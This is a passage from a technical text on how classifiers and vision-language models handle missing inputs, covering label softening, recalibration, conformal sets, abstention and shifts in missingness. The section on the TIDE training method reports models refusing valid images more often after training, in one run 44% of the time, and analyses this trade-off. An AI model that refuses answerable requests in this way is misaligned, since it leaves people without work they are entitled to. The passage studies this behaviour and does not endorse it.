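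The mixture of labels had already accounted for the missing information, and the softened targets count it a second time. For any two-class problem, if the reference prediction is $q$ and the true class gets a target of $p$, the network learns

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2p - 1)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.7$, each prediction keeps only 40% of its distance from one half. Training avoids this only if the targets match the outcome frequencies when averaged over all cases that look alike after the removal, which ordinary labels always do.

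Softening the labels can still help, because real networks don't always learn the average label. The training set may have no similar photograph from another class to match a photograph with one corner covered, so a large network can memorize that photograph's label and predict it with near certainty. A network that memorized the softened labels would predict 0.7, close to the correct 0.67. Whether softening makes a network underconfident depends on how much the network memorizes.

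### Softer labels for smaller visible areas

The best-known method of this kind comes from Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*. Developers often train classifiers on shifted or cropped copies of each image with the original label. Liu and colleagues made the label less certain as more of the image disappeared. The target for the true class is

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{min})(1 - v)^k$$

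where $v$ is the visible share of the image, $p_{min}$ is the probability of guessing correctly, and $k$ sets the shape of the curve. The other classes share the rest equally. With 100 classes and $k = 2$, the target is 0.96 when 80% of the image is visible, 0.75 at 50%, 0.37 at 20% and 0.01 when nothing is left. The shape roughly follows an experiment in which people recognized objects well until about half of each was hidden, and fell to chance when all of it was.

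The average-target rule shows what this formula would teach a network that doesn't memorize. If $h = 1 - v$ is the hidden share, $K$ is the number of classes and $\pi_j$ is the reference prediction for class $j$, the network learns

$$(1 - h^k)\,\pi_j + h^k\,\frac{1}{K}$$

With half the image hidden and $k = 2$, this is three quarters of the reference prediction plus one quarter of the uniform prediction. If the visible half justifies 90% confidence in "tiger", the network learns to give "tiger" 68%. For a blank image, the network learns the uniform prediction, which is right only if the classes are equally common.

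Liu and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

- **The information lost depends only on the visible share, and some remains until the whole image is hidden.** The bird photographs from the earlier tests are a counterexample, because one large rectangle did far more damage than scattered gaps with the same total area.
- **The original label is certain.** If the complete photograph is already ambiguous, the target starts too high.
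- **One curve fits every image.** Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't exactly true. Stripes can identify a tiger that is mostly hidden, but a cloak with little of it showing could be almost any piece of clothing.

Soft Augmentation improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs from 100 classes, an ordinary network was wrong 20.8% of the time. Larger shifts with ordinary labels raised this error rate by 2.2 percentage points, while Soft Augmentation lowered it to 18.3%. *Label smoothing*, which softens every label by the same amount, gave an error rate of 19.5%. Soft Augmentation's advantage was largest on partly covered images. When a square patch hid 80% of each ImageNet photograph, an ordinary network classified 3.4% correctly, compared with 19.0% for one trained with Soft Augmentation and RandAugment, a set of random image changes.

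Soft Augmentation also improved calibration. On ImageNet, it alone lowered the ECE from 0.051 to 0.032, while RandAugment alone lowered it to 0.041. But Liu and colleagues measured this on complete photographs and did not report calibration at each level of covering, so we don't know whether the network was too confident, not confident enough or about right on a half-hidden tiger. They also changed the cropping along with the labels, and their calibration results don't separate the two effects.

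Their best version also gave heavily cropped images less weight in the loss. Weighting alone would avoid the overshoot, because if all the cases that look alike get the same weight, their average label stays the same and the best output is still the reference prediction.

### Combining several softened changes

In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with other changes to the images, including erasing a random rectangle, adding noise, and applying TrivialAugment, which picks one of 14 transformations for each image. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over five runs. "Corrupted images" are test images degraded in 19 ways.

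| Training | Accuracy, ordinary / softened labels | Accuracy on corrupted images, ordinary / softened labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 76.6% / 78.0% | 46.1% / 43.5% |
| Random erasing | 75.7% / 76.2% | 47.8% / 48.0% |
| TrivialAugment, then ordinary or softened cropping | 80.2% / 80.5% | 62.6% / 61.9% |
| TrivialAugment, with its own transformations softened by Liu's curve | 80.2% / 79.7% | 62.6% / 60.0% |

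Softening the labels helped when cropping was the only change made to the training images, but most of the gain disappeared when the images were already varied. Siedel and colleagues think that variety prevents overfitting, so softening the labels helps less. This fits the memorization explanation. They also suggest that very uncertain labels may stop a network from learning to recognize an object despite the change. They recommend softening only when one type of change dominates the training data.

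When they applied several softened changes to one image, they multiplied the target confidences. With few classes, the product can fall below chance. In a two-class problem, two changes that each justify a target of 0.7 would give 0.49, which slightly favours the wrong class. Multiplying each target's distance above chance would prevent this, but would still count the missing information twice.

Siedel and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. Their results show that softening can stop helping a network choose the right class, but they don't show how it affects the network's confidence.

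### Penalizing rises in confidence

A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and penalize the model whenever its confidence rises after an input is removed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* for models that combine several *modalities*, or kinds of input, such as a photograph and a text description. They first tested two models designed for incomplete data, removing modalities one at a time in random order until one was left. Confidence rose in 3 to 44% of the removals, depending on the model and dataset.

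For each removal, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; \text{confidence after removal} - \text{confidence before}\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if confidence falls or stays the same, whereas Muhamath's ordering loss required confidence to fall by a set margin. Ma and colleagues also tried minimizing the difference in every case, including when confidence had already fallen. The model's confidence after a removal then became extremely small, even when the remaining modality was enough for a confident correct answer.

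The one-sided penalty reduced the share of rises in confidence in all ten comparisons, to between 2% and 30%. The models without the penalty also trained on incomplete cases, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

A trustworthy model can become more confident when it loses a modality, although Ma and colleagues assume it never should. They support this assumption with the fact that a larger set of inputs carries at least as much information about the outcome. That fact holds on average, but they apply the penalty to single cases. In the earlier two-test example, the reference prediction becomes more confident on 13% of removals, for instance when A's result is removed for a patient who tested positive on A and negative on B.

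A strong penalty would damage the predictions for this patient even when both results are available. The model can avoid the penalty by lowering its confidence after A is lost, by raising it beforehand, or both. Suppose each patient appears once with both results and once with a randomly chosen test removed. The best compromise is 94% confidence in "healthy" with or without A. A patient with a positive A and a negative B then gets a 6% probability of disease instead of 20%, and a patient with only a negative B gets 6% instead of 3%. If the classification loss is cross-entropy, a $\lambda$ of about 3 is enough to cause this. Ma and colleagues used values from 5 to 75 for these two models, although their data differ from this example. Penalizing a rise in *average* confidence over many cases would fit the theory better.

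The penalty also misses some overconfident models. If confidence falls from 99.9 to 99% when the right answer is 67%, the penalty is zero.

Ma and colleagues have some evidence that rises in confidence can be a symptom of a real fault. They trained a third model, which combines photographs with depth images, from several random starting points. The versions that relied most heavily on one modality also had the most rises, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 on two datasets. In the main results, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points, although they note that most of the gains for the two original models were small compared with the variation between runs. The penalty helped most when one modality was very noisy. On a set of bird images, it raised accuracy with noise in the first modality from 71% to 81%.

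It is much less clear whether the probabilities moved toward the reference prediction. Log loss would show this, at least for complete inputs, but it changed by no more than 0.02 in seven of the eight main comparisons. One of the original models, CPM-Nets, had a log loss of 2.05 on the ten classes of birds, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prediction. It was severely underconfident on complete inputs, typically giving the true class a probability of only about 13% even though it was right 87% of the time. Many of its rises in confidence may therefore have been tiny changes between very low values.

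The premise that a model should be less confident when it sees less is still common in medical work. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) proposes a check for written explanations whose wording stays confident as modalities disappear. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) instead adjusts confidence outside training, using each modality's average importance across patients. Such an average cannot distinguish a patient for whom losing test A should lower confidence from one for whom losing it should raise confidence.

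### Teaching vision-language models to decline

Training a vision-language model can change what it writes as well as its probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues developed a training method, TIDE, to prevent the mirages described earlier.

TIDE first trains the part of the model that passes image features to the language model, by contrasting the correct image for each question with incorrect ones. On its own, this step made mirages more common in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model then trains on every question four times, with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The target is the usual answer for the correct image and, for the other three, a statement that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question is about.

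Ahmed and colleagues trained the ten open models on 3,000 questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Training lowered their mirage rates on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown with the question | What the rate counts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
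| Unrelated | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Another patient's chest X-ray is still the hardest case, because the model has to detect that details don't fit the question. A second language model classified the answers, and comparison with human labels showed that it labeled too many as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

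The choice of training images made a large difference. On a separate set of questions, training only on correct images raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45 to 96%. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images, but the rate on wrong images was still 92%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images also did little good, leaving the rate at 77%. Training with all four kinds of image cut it to 6%. As with random removal, the model learned to handle the failures its training included. Two randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as one similar and one unrelated image, so the wrong images didn't need careful selection.

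False refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25.0% across Qwen's four runs. Runs with fewer mirages generally had more refusals. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 53 to 36%. Ahmed and colleagues could adjust this trade-off after training by lowering the logit of the token that begins a refusal. For one Qwen run, this cut false refusals from 29 to 10% and left the mirage rate at 10%. When they matched two runs' refusal rates this way, the mirage rates differed by less than 3 points. The runs therefore seem to differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and much less in how well they detect a bad image.

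Whether the added false refusals are acceptable depends on how often images fail. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions arrive with a bad image. At the average rates in the table, training adds about 1,200 false refusals. If all the bad images are black, it prevents about 74 mirages, or one for every 16 false refusals added. If they are all scans of the wrong patient, it prevents about 13, or one for every 92. Ordinary software can detect a completely black image without retraining the model, so wrong-patient scans are the stronger reason to use TIDE, but it helps least with them.

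TIDE corrects the model's false claim to have seen the evidence, but its refusals also leave out what the model could infer from the question. It would be more useful to train the model to report that the image is blank and then give its best estimate from the question alone. Ahmed and colleagues did not try this, but they found that one shared refusal sentence worked as well as separate ones, so the exact wording may not matter much.

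### When extra caution is a fault and when it is a reasonable margin

Over-correction does the most harm when the outcome is rare. The next table returns to the disease that affects 10% of patients. It shows what a network learns if softening moves each prediction 60% of the way to the uniform prediction, as targets of 0.7 and 0.3 do, or 60% of the way to the base rate.

| Results available | Right probability | Softened toward uniform | Softened toward the base rate |
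|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| B negative | 3% | 31% | 7% |
| None | 10% | 34% | 10% |

If the doctor treats everyone above 5%, she should leave the patient with a negative B untreated, but either kind of softening would lead her to treat him or her. Softening toward the base rate gives the right answer when every result is missing, but it weakens the evidence when a result is available. The entropy term that Feng and colleagues used has the same problem as softening toward uniform.

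A fixed amount of softening preserves the order of the patients, so the evidence may still be recoverable. Someone who knows that the targets were 0.7 and 0.3 can turn 0.57 back into 0.67. But the conversion magnifies any error in the network's output two and a half times, and it is impossible if both targets are 0.5. A doctor who takes the output at face value loses the information even when the conversion is possible.

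A margin is easier to defend when the network is likely to be overconfident. Suppose the right answer is 0.67, and a network trained on ordinary labels might either learn it correctly or memorize the training data and answer 0.90. Softening turns these outputs into 0.57 and 0.66. This adds 0.03 bits of log loss if the network would have learned the right answer, and removes 0.29 bits if it would have memorized. The margin is therefore worth using if the chance of such overconfidence is above about one in ten, which seems quite possible with a small training set and a large network.

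A margin is also useful for losses that never occurred in training, if the caution carries over to them. The evidence that it does is mixed. Training Qwen on black images did not help it handle wrong ones. However, after training on all four kinds of image, without the contrast step, the model's refusal rate rose from 22% to 75% as Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, which had not been done in training. Some of those refusals may have been unnecessary, since a blurred image can still contain the answer.

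Harmful errors are a weaker reason to change the probabilities, because a doctor can account for the harm when she sets her treatment threshold. If the software acts on a threshold that nobody can change, a margin may be the only protection. The margin then has to move predictions away from the more harmful error, which may not mean toward 50%. Raising a 3% risk to 31% protects against a missed disease, but it would be the wrong adjustment if the treatment were more dangerous than the disease.

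A developer can check whether a margin is needed by first training the network with ordinary labels and randomly removed inputs, then measuring its calibration on held-out cases with the kinds of missing inputs it is expected to face. If the network is already calibrated on those cases and uses the remaining inputs well, softening its targets would make those predictions worse.

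## Recalibrating, giving sets of answers and abstaining

Many hospitals use a model they cannot retrain, but they can still change how they use its output. An engineer can correct the probabilities, replace the single answer with a set of possible answers, or have the software withhold its answer until someone supplies the missing input.

### Correcting the probabilities for the amount missing

Engineers usually correct a model with temperature scaling, dividing every logit by one number fitted on complete records. This can fail when inputs are missing. The overconfident model in the earlier three-test example gives the right probabilities when all three results are available, so its best temperature is 1, which changes nothing. With two results missing, it is still 98% confident but right for only 80% of patients.

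Fitting a temperature on records with two missing results would help, but no single temperature is right for every patient. After one positive result, the model's logit for "ill" exceeds its logit for "healthy" by 3.47. The correct difference is 0.69, which requires a temperature of 5. After one negative result, the difference is −4.85 and should be −2.08, which requires a temperature of 2.3. Multiplying the difference by one third and then subtracting 0.46 gives the right answer in both cases. With only one result missing, the right correction is to multiply by two thirds and subtract 0.23. The correction therefore needs a shift as well as a scale, and both depend on how many results are missing.

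MCal, the method that *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* introduces, makes this kind of correction for any number of classes. It leaves the model unchanged and transforms its logits $z$ into

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix that rescales and mixes the logits and $b$ adds a constant to each. To fit $W$ and $b$, the researchers removed inputs from complete cases, ran the model on both versions, and trained the corrector with cross-entropy to recover the model's top answer on the complete version. They recommend a separate corrector for each removal rate, such as 10%, 20% and so on. Software then applies the one closest to the share of inputs missing from the new case. The training loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the fitting could get stuck.

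A vision transformer recognized a tumour in a complete brain scan but answered "healthy" when other parts of the image were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. The score for this missingness bias compares how often each class is the top answer before and after such removals, with zero meaning no difference. On one of three sets of medical images, MCal lowered the score from 0.170 to 0.009, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.165. Retraining the network on images with gaps lowered it to 0.0007 for brain scans and to between 0.02 and 0.03 for the other two sets. On one of three sets of tabular data, MCal reached 0.00002, while retraining did not get below 0.005 on any of the three.

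The comparison with temperature scaling is less informative than it looks. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, which cannot change which one is largest. Since this score counts only top answers, temperature scaling had almost no chance of improving it. The score also penalizes shifts in the top answers that even a perfect predictor would show. In the two-test example, a perfect predictor's share of "ill" answers correctly falls from 9% to zero when both results are missing, which would give it a score of 0.09.

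An affine correction like MCal can use only the information left in the logits. Another model in the three-test example returned the base rate whenever any result was missing. Its logits are then the same for every patient, so no corrector can distinguish between these patients based on them. The model that treated every missing test as negative can be corrected exactly by adding 1.39 to the difference in logits for each missing test.

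That repair can depend on the amount missing alone because the three tests are equally reliable. In the two-test example, a network that treats missing results as negative needs an extra 2.20 when A is missing and 1.39 when B is missing. A single corrector for "one result missing" would have to use a value in between. If only a few patterns of gaps occur, an engineer should fit one corrector to each pattern. A large $W$ can also overfit, since with 1,000 classes it has a million entries. MCal's developers suggest penalizing large values or giving each class only its own scale and shift.

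### When restoring the original answer is right

MCal tries to restore the prediction that the model would have made from the complete input. This is clearly right for the brain scan, because the blacked-out areas were irrelevant and the tumour was still visible. It also suits MCal's intended purpose of explaining a model's behaviour by removing its inputs, because the answer that needs explaining is the model's own.

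If the corrector were flexible enough and trained with cross-entropy, it would learn the probability that the top answer would have been "ill" given the complete record. A hospital needs the probability of disease, which can be different. The table compares the two probabilities for the two-test example.

| Results available | Right probability of disease | Probability that the complete record leads to "ill" |
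|---|---|---|
| A positive, B missing | 50% | 50% |
| B positive, A missing | 31% | 35% |
| A negative, B missing | 1.2% | 0% |
| Both missing | 10% | 9% |
| A positive, B negative | 20% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying because the record is complete and the model's top answer is "healthy", so a corrector that learned to reproduce that answer perfectly would turn a 20% risk into 0%. A doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk is above 5% would then miss every ill patient in this group. MCal improved accuracy at every removal rate, but this error would not lower accuracy, since "healthy" is the more likely answer at both 20% and 0% risk.

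An engineer who knows the true diagnoses of the calibration patients can fix this by fitting $W$ and $b$ to those diagnoses instead of to the model's answers. The loss is still convex, and minimizing it now brings the corrected prediction as close to the reference prediction as an affine correction can. The corrected model becomes less certain where the lost inputs mattered and recovers its original answer where they did not.

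### Giving a set of answers

A predictor can also express uncertainty by returning several possible answers, and *conformal prediction* is a way to decide how many. An engineer runs the finished model on, say, 99 calibration patients whose diagnoses are known and gives each patient a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the software will list every diagnosis that has a probability of at least 0.15 for a new patient. The new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the true diagnosis. This works even for a badly calibrated model, provided that the new patient and the calibration patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

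For a numerical outcome, the method gives an interval. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proved that the interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true value, also holds after missing inputs are filled in, whatever caused the gaps and with almost any way of filling them. But this coverage is an average over all patients. If 80% of patients have complete records, coverage of 95% for them and only 70% for everyone else still averages to 90%.

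Such differences arise because the right width for an interval depends on which inputs are missing. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of independent inputs with variance 1, plus random noise with variance 1. With every input available, a 90% interval is 3.3 units wide. If an input with a weight of 3 goes missing, the remaining variance rises from 1 to 10 and the interval should be 10.4 units wide. An interval of the original width would contain the outcome only 40% of the time.

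A model does not necessarily learn to widen its intervals when more inputs are missing. In simulations with ten inputs, Zaffran and colleagues gave a neural network indicators of which inputs were missing and trained it to predict the ends of the interval directly. With 500 training cases, the intervals had nearly the same width regardless of how many inputs were missing, and coverage fell as more went missing. Larger training sets reduced the problem. In their 2024 paper, Zaffran and colleagues show why the indicators are needed. Without them, if missing inputs are filled with expected values and a linear model predicts the ends of the interval, the intervals have the same average width for every pattern of missing inputs. This filling can be enough for predicting the average outcome in the same setting.

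### Masking the calibration cases

The repair is to calibrate on cases with the same gaps as the new patient. Few hospitals have enough of those, so Zaffran and colleagues create them. For a patient who has a blood test but no scan, the procedure is:

1. Set aside calibration patients whom the model did not train on.
2. Keep those who have at least the inputs that the new patient has. Patients without a blood test drop out.
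3. Delete the scan from every remaining record that has one, so that all the records have the same gap.
4. Fill the gaps as usual, run the model and compute the scores.
5. Use these scores to set the width of the new patient's interval.

The model stays the same, and the software can reuse the scores for the next patient who has no scan. The method can also help with rare patterns of missing inputs, because nobody in the calibration data needs to have had exactly the new patient's gaps, as long as enough people had fewer.

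When there are many inputs, step 2 may discard nearly all the calibration patients. A second version keeps them all, so some have more gaps than the new patient. To make them comparable, the software temporarily gives the new patient each calibration patient's extra gaps in turn, computes an interval each time, and then combines the ends of these intervals. The combined interval tends to be wider than necessary. Its guarantee also requires that losing inputs never narrows the true range of outcomes, which the earlier example with $X = 3$ showed can be false. The 2024 paper extends the method to classification and lets an engineer choose a compromise between the two versions.

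Step 3 uses patients whose scans the software deleted to stand in for patients who never had a scan, which requires the strong assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike. Zaffran and colleagues therefore need the same two assumptions as for their result on variance: inputs are missing completely at random, and the gaps carry no further information about the outcome. These may hold when a scanner breaks, but they fail when a clinic skips scans for people who look well, because the deleted scans then belonged to people who looked ill.

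In the 2024 paper's simulations, the method maintained coverage in 16 settings where the gaps depended on the inputs, even on the missing values themselves. When the gaps provided information about the outcome beyond what the inputs provided, the method lost coverage unless the imputation was accurate enough. So the second assumption seems to matter more in practice, although these were artificial data.

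Zaffran and colleagues also tried the method on records of 28,855 trauma patients, predicting their blood platelet level on arrival at hospital. On average, 7% of the values were missing. Ordinary conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target overall but fell short of it for patients with complete records. Masking the calibration cases raised coverage for this group above 90% and moved it closer to the target for the other common patterns of missing values. The intervals were also shorter on average, so the gain came from matching their width to each pattern rather than widening them all.

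A set with one answer can still be misleading. Suppose the software lists both "ill" and "healthy" for 60 of 100 patients and gives the other 40 a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 10 of them. The sets contain the truth for 90 patients, as promised, but a quarter of the single diagnoses are wrong. If 90% of people are healthy, a patient without any results may also get the single answer "healthy", based only on the base rate. A doctor who wants single diagnoses to be reliable needs a different guarantee.

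### When to abstain

The simplest rule for abstention goes back to work by Chow in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $d$. If the model's confidence is $c$, answering has an expected cost of $1 - c$, so the model should answer when

$$c > 1 - d$$

If checking a case by hand is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 90%. The rewards that Kang and colleagues used correspond to a threshold of 80%, because at that confidence the expected gain from a right answer (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss from a wrong one (0.2 × 4).

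Hospitals may find it easier to state an acceptable error rate than a cost. In *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) work out how to reach a chosen error rate with the fewest abstentions, which they call *indecisions*. They prove that the best rule, like Chow's, answers when the probability of the top answer is above a threshold and abstains when it is below. If necessary, the rule chooses at random whether to answer or abstain in cases exactly on the threshold.

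Suppose test B is unavailable and 1,000 patients have only test A. The 820 with a negative result get the answer "healthy", which is wrong for 10 of them. For the 180 with a positive result, either answer is wrong half the time. If the software answers every case, its error rate is 10%. To reach 5%, it can answer all the negative cases and 69 of the positive ones, chosen at random. If it abstains on all 180 positive cases, the error rate among its answers drops to 1.2%.

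Abstaining on more patients cannot lower the error rate any further, because the model cannot distinguish between the remaining patients. Ndaoud and colleagues show that a classifier can reach any error rate above zero by abstaining if one answer is almost certain for some cases. Missing inputs can leave no such cases. Abstaining only selects the easier cases, so making a hard case easier requires the missing result. If B were available again, the software could reach an error rate of 0.3% by answering only for the 650 patients who are negative on both tests.

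The error rate of 1.2% also leaves out the 180 patients who got no answer. They include 90 of the 100 who are ill, and someone still has to decide what to do about them. The software classified the other ten ill patients as healthy. Ndaoud and colleagues also derive a rule with separate limits for errors on each class, which would expose this problem. Another version fixes the number of abstentions, for a clinic whose experts can review only a limited number of cases a day.

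Ndaoud and colleagues point out that a classifier can reach a low error rate by abstaining on nearly everything, but this leaves the work to human experts. They also show that a few abstentions are enough in some problems, such as telling apart two groups whose measurements follow overlapping normal distributions. If the distance between the groups is more than half of what the classifier would need to reach a very low target error rate without abstaining, the share of cases on which it must abstain shrinks toward zero as the target gets lower.

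An engineer doesn't know the true probabilities, so has to choose the threshold using the model's confidence on held-out cases. Ndaoud and colleagues warn that their procedure for this does not by itself guarantee the error rate on new cases. A threshold can also fail when inputs are missing. The overconfident model in the three-test example gives at least 97% confidence to every patient with a single result, so with a threshold of 95% it would never abstain for these patients, and 20% of its answers would be wrong. After the correction described earlier, its confidence is 67% or 89%, so it would abstain for all of them at the same threshold. The engineer should therefore correct the probabilities for missing inputs before setting a threshold.

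### Would the missing input change the decision?

When a doctor can still order the missing test, low confidence is a poor guide to whether she should. Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, distinguish the probability that an answer is right from the probability that it would stay the same if the missing values became known. They call these *soft* and *hard* confidence. If $p_k$ is the full-input probability of answer $k$, which varies with the missing values, then

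$$c_{soft} = \max_k E[\,p_k \mid x_{obs}\,], \qquad c_{hard} = \max_k P\big(k \text{ has the highest } p \mid x_{obs}\big)$$

Soft confidence is the confidence of the reference prediction. Suppose a patient has a 50% probability of disease, and the missing test would leave it at 50% whatever the result. Soft confidence is 50%, but there is no reason to order the test.

Hard confidence concerns the top answer, but a doctor may treat at some other probability. Burnett and colleagues propose an extension for errors that do unequal harm. To see why this matters in the two-test example, suppose the doctor treats every patient whose probability of disease is above 30%, which is the right threshold if treating a healthy person does 3 units of harm and leaving an ill one untreated does 7. The last column of the table gives the average harm she would avoid by learning the missing results before deciding.

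| Results available | Probability of disease | Decision now | Chance that the missing results reverse it | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive, B missing | 50% | Treat | 50% | 0.50 |
| A negative, B missing | 1.2% | Do not treat | 0% | 0 |
| B positive, A missing | 31% | Treat | 65% | 1.65 |
| B negative, A missing | 2.7% | Do not treat | 0% | 0 |
| Both missing | 10% | Do not treat | 9% | 0.45 |

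If A is positive, the missing B result would be negative half the time. The probability of disease would then fall to 20%, and the doctor would not treat. If A is negative, even a positive B would raise the probability only to 5%, so the doctor can decide without it.

The patient with a positive B shows how confidence can mislead. The model is more confident about this patient (69% for "healthy") than about the one with a positive A (50%), yet this patient's missing result is more likely to reverse the decision and is worth over three times as much. This is because the probability of disease is just above the treatment threshold and the missing test, A, is the more reliable of the two. Treating is still the better choice if the doctor has to act now, although with the full results she would leave 65% of these patients untreated.

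Hard confidence is also easy to misread in this case, because it refers to whichever answer the complete record would most often support. With the doctor's threshold, that answer is "do not treat", and the hard confidence is 65%. If the software displayed this number beside its current recommendation to treat, she could easily take it as the chance that the recommendation would stand, which is only 35%. The software should report the chance that the complete record would support its current recommendation.

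A test may not be worth doing even if its result is likely to change the decision. For the patient with a positive A, learning B avoids 0.50 units of harm on average, one sixth of the harm of treating a healthy person. If B is a risky biopsy that does 1 unit of harm, the doctor should treat without it, although the result would have a 50% chance of changing her decision. If B is a cheap blood test, she should order it. When both results are missing, the same calculation shows which test to order first. Learning A alone avoids 0.36 units of harm, and learning B alone avoids only 0.02.

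An engineer who already uses multiple imputation can estimate these chances with little extra computation. The software runs the model on several random draws of the missing values, so it only has to count how often the decision changes. For images, each draw can take minutes, so Burnett and colleagues trained a second network to predict the whole distribution of the original model's answers directly from the incomplete image. To test it, they deleted inputs from complete cases and checked how often the answer stayed the same once the inputs were restored. Among cases with a hard confidence of 80%, the answer should stay the same 80% of the time.

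Burnett and colleagues compared both approaches on photographs of faces with the top or bottom half hidden. Drawing 30 versions of each face with an image generator took about an hour and a half per photograph, while the direct method took under a second. After recalibration, the average gap between stated and actual stability was about 0.6 percentage points for both methods when the question was whether the person had blond hair. When the question was whether the person was smiling, the gap was 7.0 points for the direct method and 1.4 for the generator. The direct method also identified smiles less accurately (77% correct versus 86%). Burnett and colleagues describe the two methods' calibration as comparable, but this is true only for the easier questions.

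The direct method needs complete training data, which a hospital that orders tests selectively may not have. Hard confidence also compares a model only with itself. A model that ignores the scan gives the same answer with or without it, so its hard confidence is 100% even when the scan would have shown a doctor that the answer is wrong.

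## When the pattern of missing inputs changes after deployment

Most of the methods so far assume that inputs go missing after deployment for the same reasons as in the training data. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and its doctors order test B for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, because they notice symptoms that nobody records. Of 1,000 patients, 730 don't get the test, and only 10 of those 730 are ill. A model trained at this hospital predicts a 1.4% risk of disease for a patient without a result, which is correct there.

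A second hospital has the same kind of patients, but its testing machine is broken. Nobody gets the test, so a missing result is not evidence about a patient's health, and the right prediction is the base rate of 10%. The model still predicts 1.4%, which understates the risk about sevenfold and makes it nearly 99% confident that each patient is healthy. A doctor who relies on the model and treats only patients with a predicted risk above 5% would leave all 100 ill patients in every 1,000 untreated.

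Other evidence doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose the patient also tested positive on A, the more reliable test from the earlier example, and the first hospital's doctors ordered B without looking at A. The model learned to predict an 11% chance of illness for such patients, but at the second hospital half of them are ill.

Even if the machine fails for only one patient in ten at the first hospital, the right prediction for a patient without a result rises from 1.4% to 2.5%.

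### Which changes leave the reference prediction valid

Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, define a missingness shift as a change in the probability of some pattern of gaps, given the complete inputs. They call the shift *ignorable* if, both in training and in use, the pattern depends only on observed inputs. If the population stays the same, an ignorable shift leaves the reference prediction unchanged for every pattern. Bayes' rule shows why:

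$$P(y \mid x_{obs}, m) = P(y \mid x_{obs}) \times \frac{P(m \mid x_{obs}, y)}{P(m \mid x_{obs})}$$

The pattern of gaps $m$ affects the prediction only through the fraction on the right. If the observed inputs fully account for the pattern, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so it is 1. At the first hospital they differ, because the test is missing for 10% of ill patients and 73% of all patients. The fraction is therefore 0.137, which lowers the predicted chance of illness from the base rate of 10% to 1.4%. At the second hospital the test is missing for everyone, so the fraction is 1.

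The table applies this to several changes. Except in the third row, test B is the model's only input.

| Change | Example | Right prediction without test B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| More gaps, unrelated to the patient | The laboratory loses 30% of samples instead of 5% | 10%, then 10% |
| More gaps, for the same informative reason | Doctors save the test for clearer cases, and now order it for 60% of the ill and 5% of the healthy | 1.4%, then 4.5% |
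| A new reason that depends only on observed inputs | The laboratory used to lose samples at random, and doctors now skip B when A is negative | 1.2%, then 1.2%, for patients with a negative A |
| A new reason in place of an informative one | The machine breaks | 1.4%, then 10% |
| A changed population | The laboratory loses samples at random, but the base rate rises to 30% | 10%, then 30% |

Having more gaps for the same reasons is therefore generally safe only if those reasons were uninformative, or if the model already observes whatever they depend on. Otherwise, the prediction can still stay correct by luck. Suppose the first hospital's doctors tested more people, so that the test was missing for 5% of the ill and 40% of the healthy instead of 10% and 80%. The right prediction would still be 1.4%, because the test would still be eight times as likely to be missing for a healthy person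 as for an ill one. Rockenschaub and colleagues accordingly state only that the reference prediction is not guaranteed to stay correct under a non-ignorable shift.

A new reason for an input to be missing can be harmless even when the illness rate changes a lot. In the third row, the rate among patients without B falls from 10% to 1.2%, but a model that uses A needs no correction because A fully explains the difference.

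A change in the population can make predictions wrong for incomplete records but not for complete ones, as in Khosravi and colleagues' example. The share of patients with a positive A who would test positive on B could rise from half to 80%, while each combination of results still implies the same risk. If so, the correct prediction for patients with a positive A and no B result rises from 50% to 68%. Checking the model only on complete records would not reveal the error.

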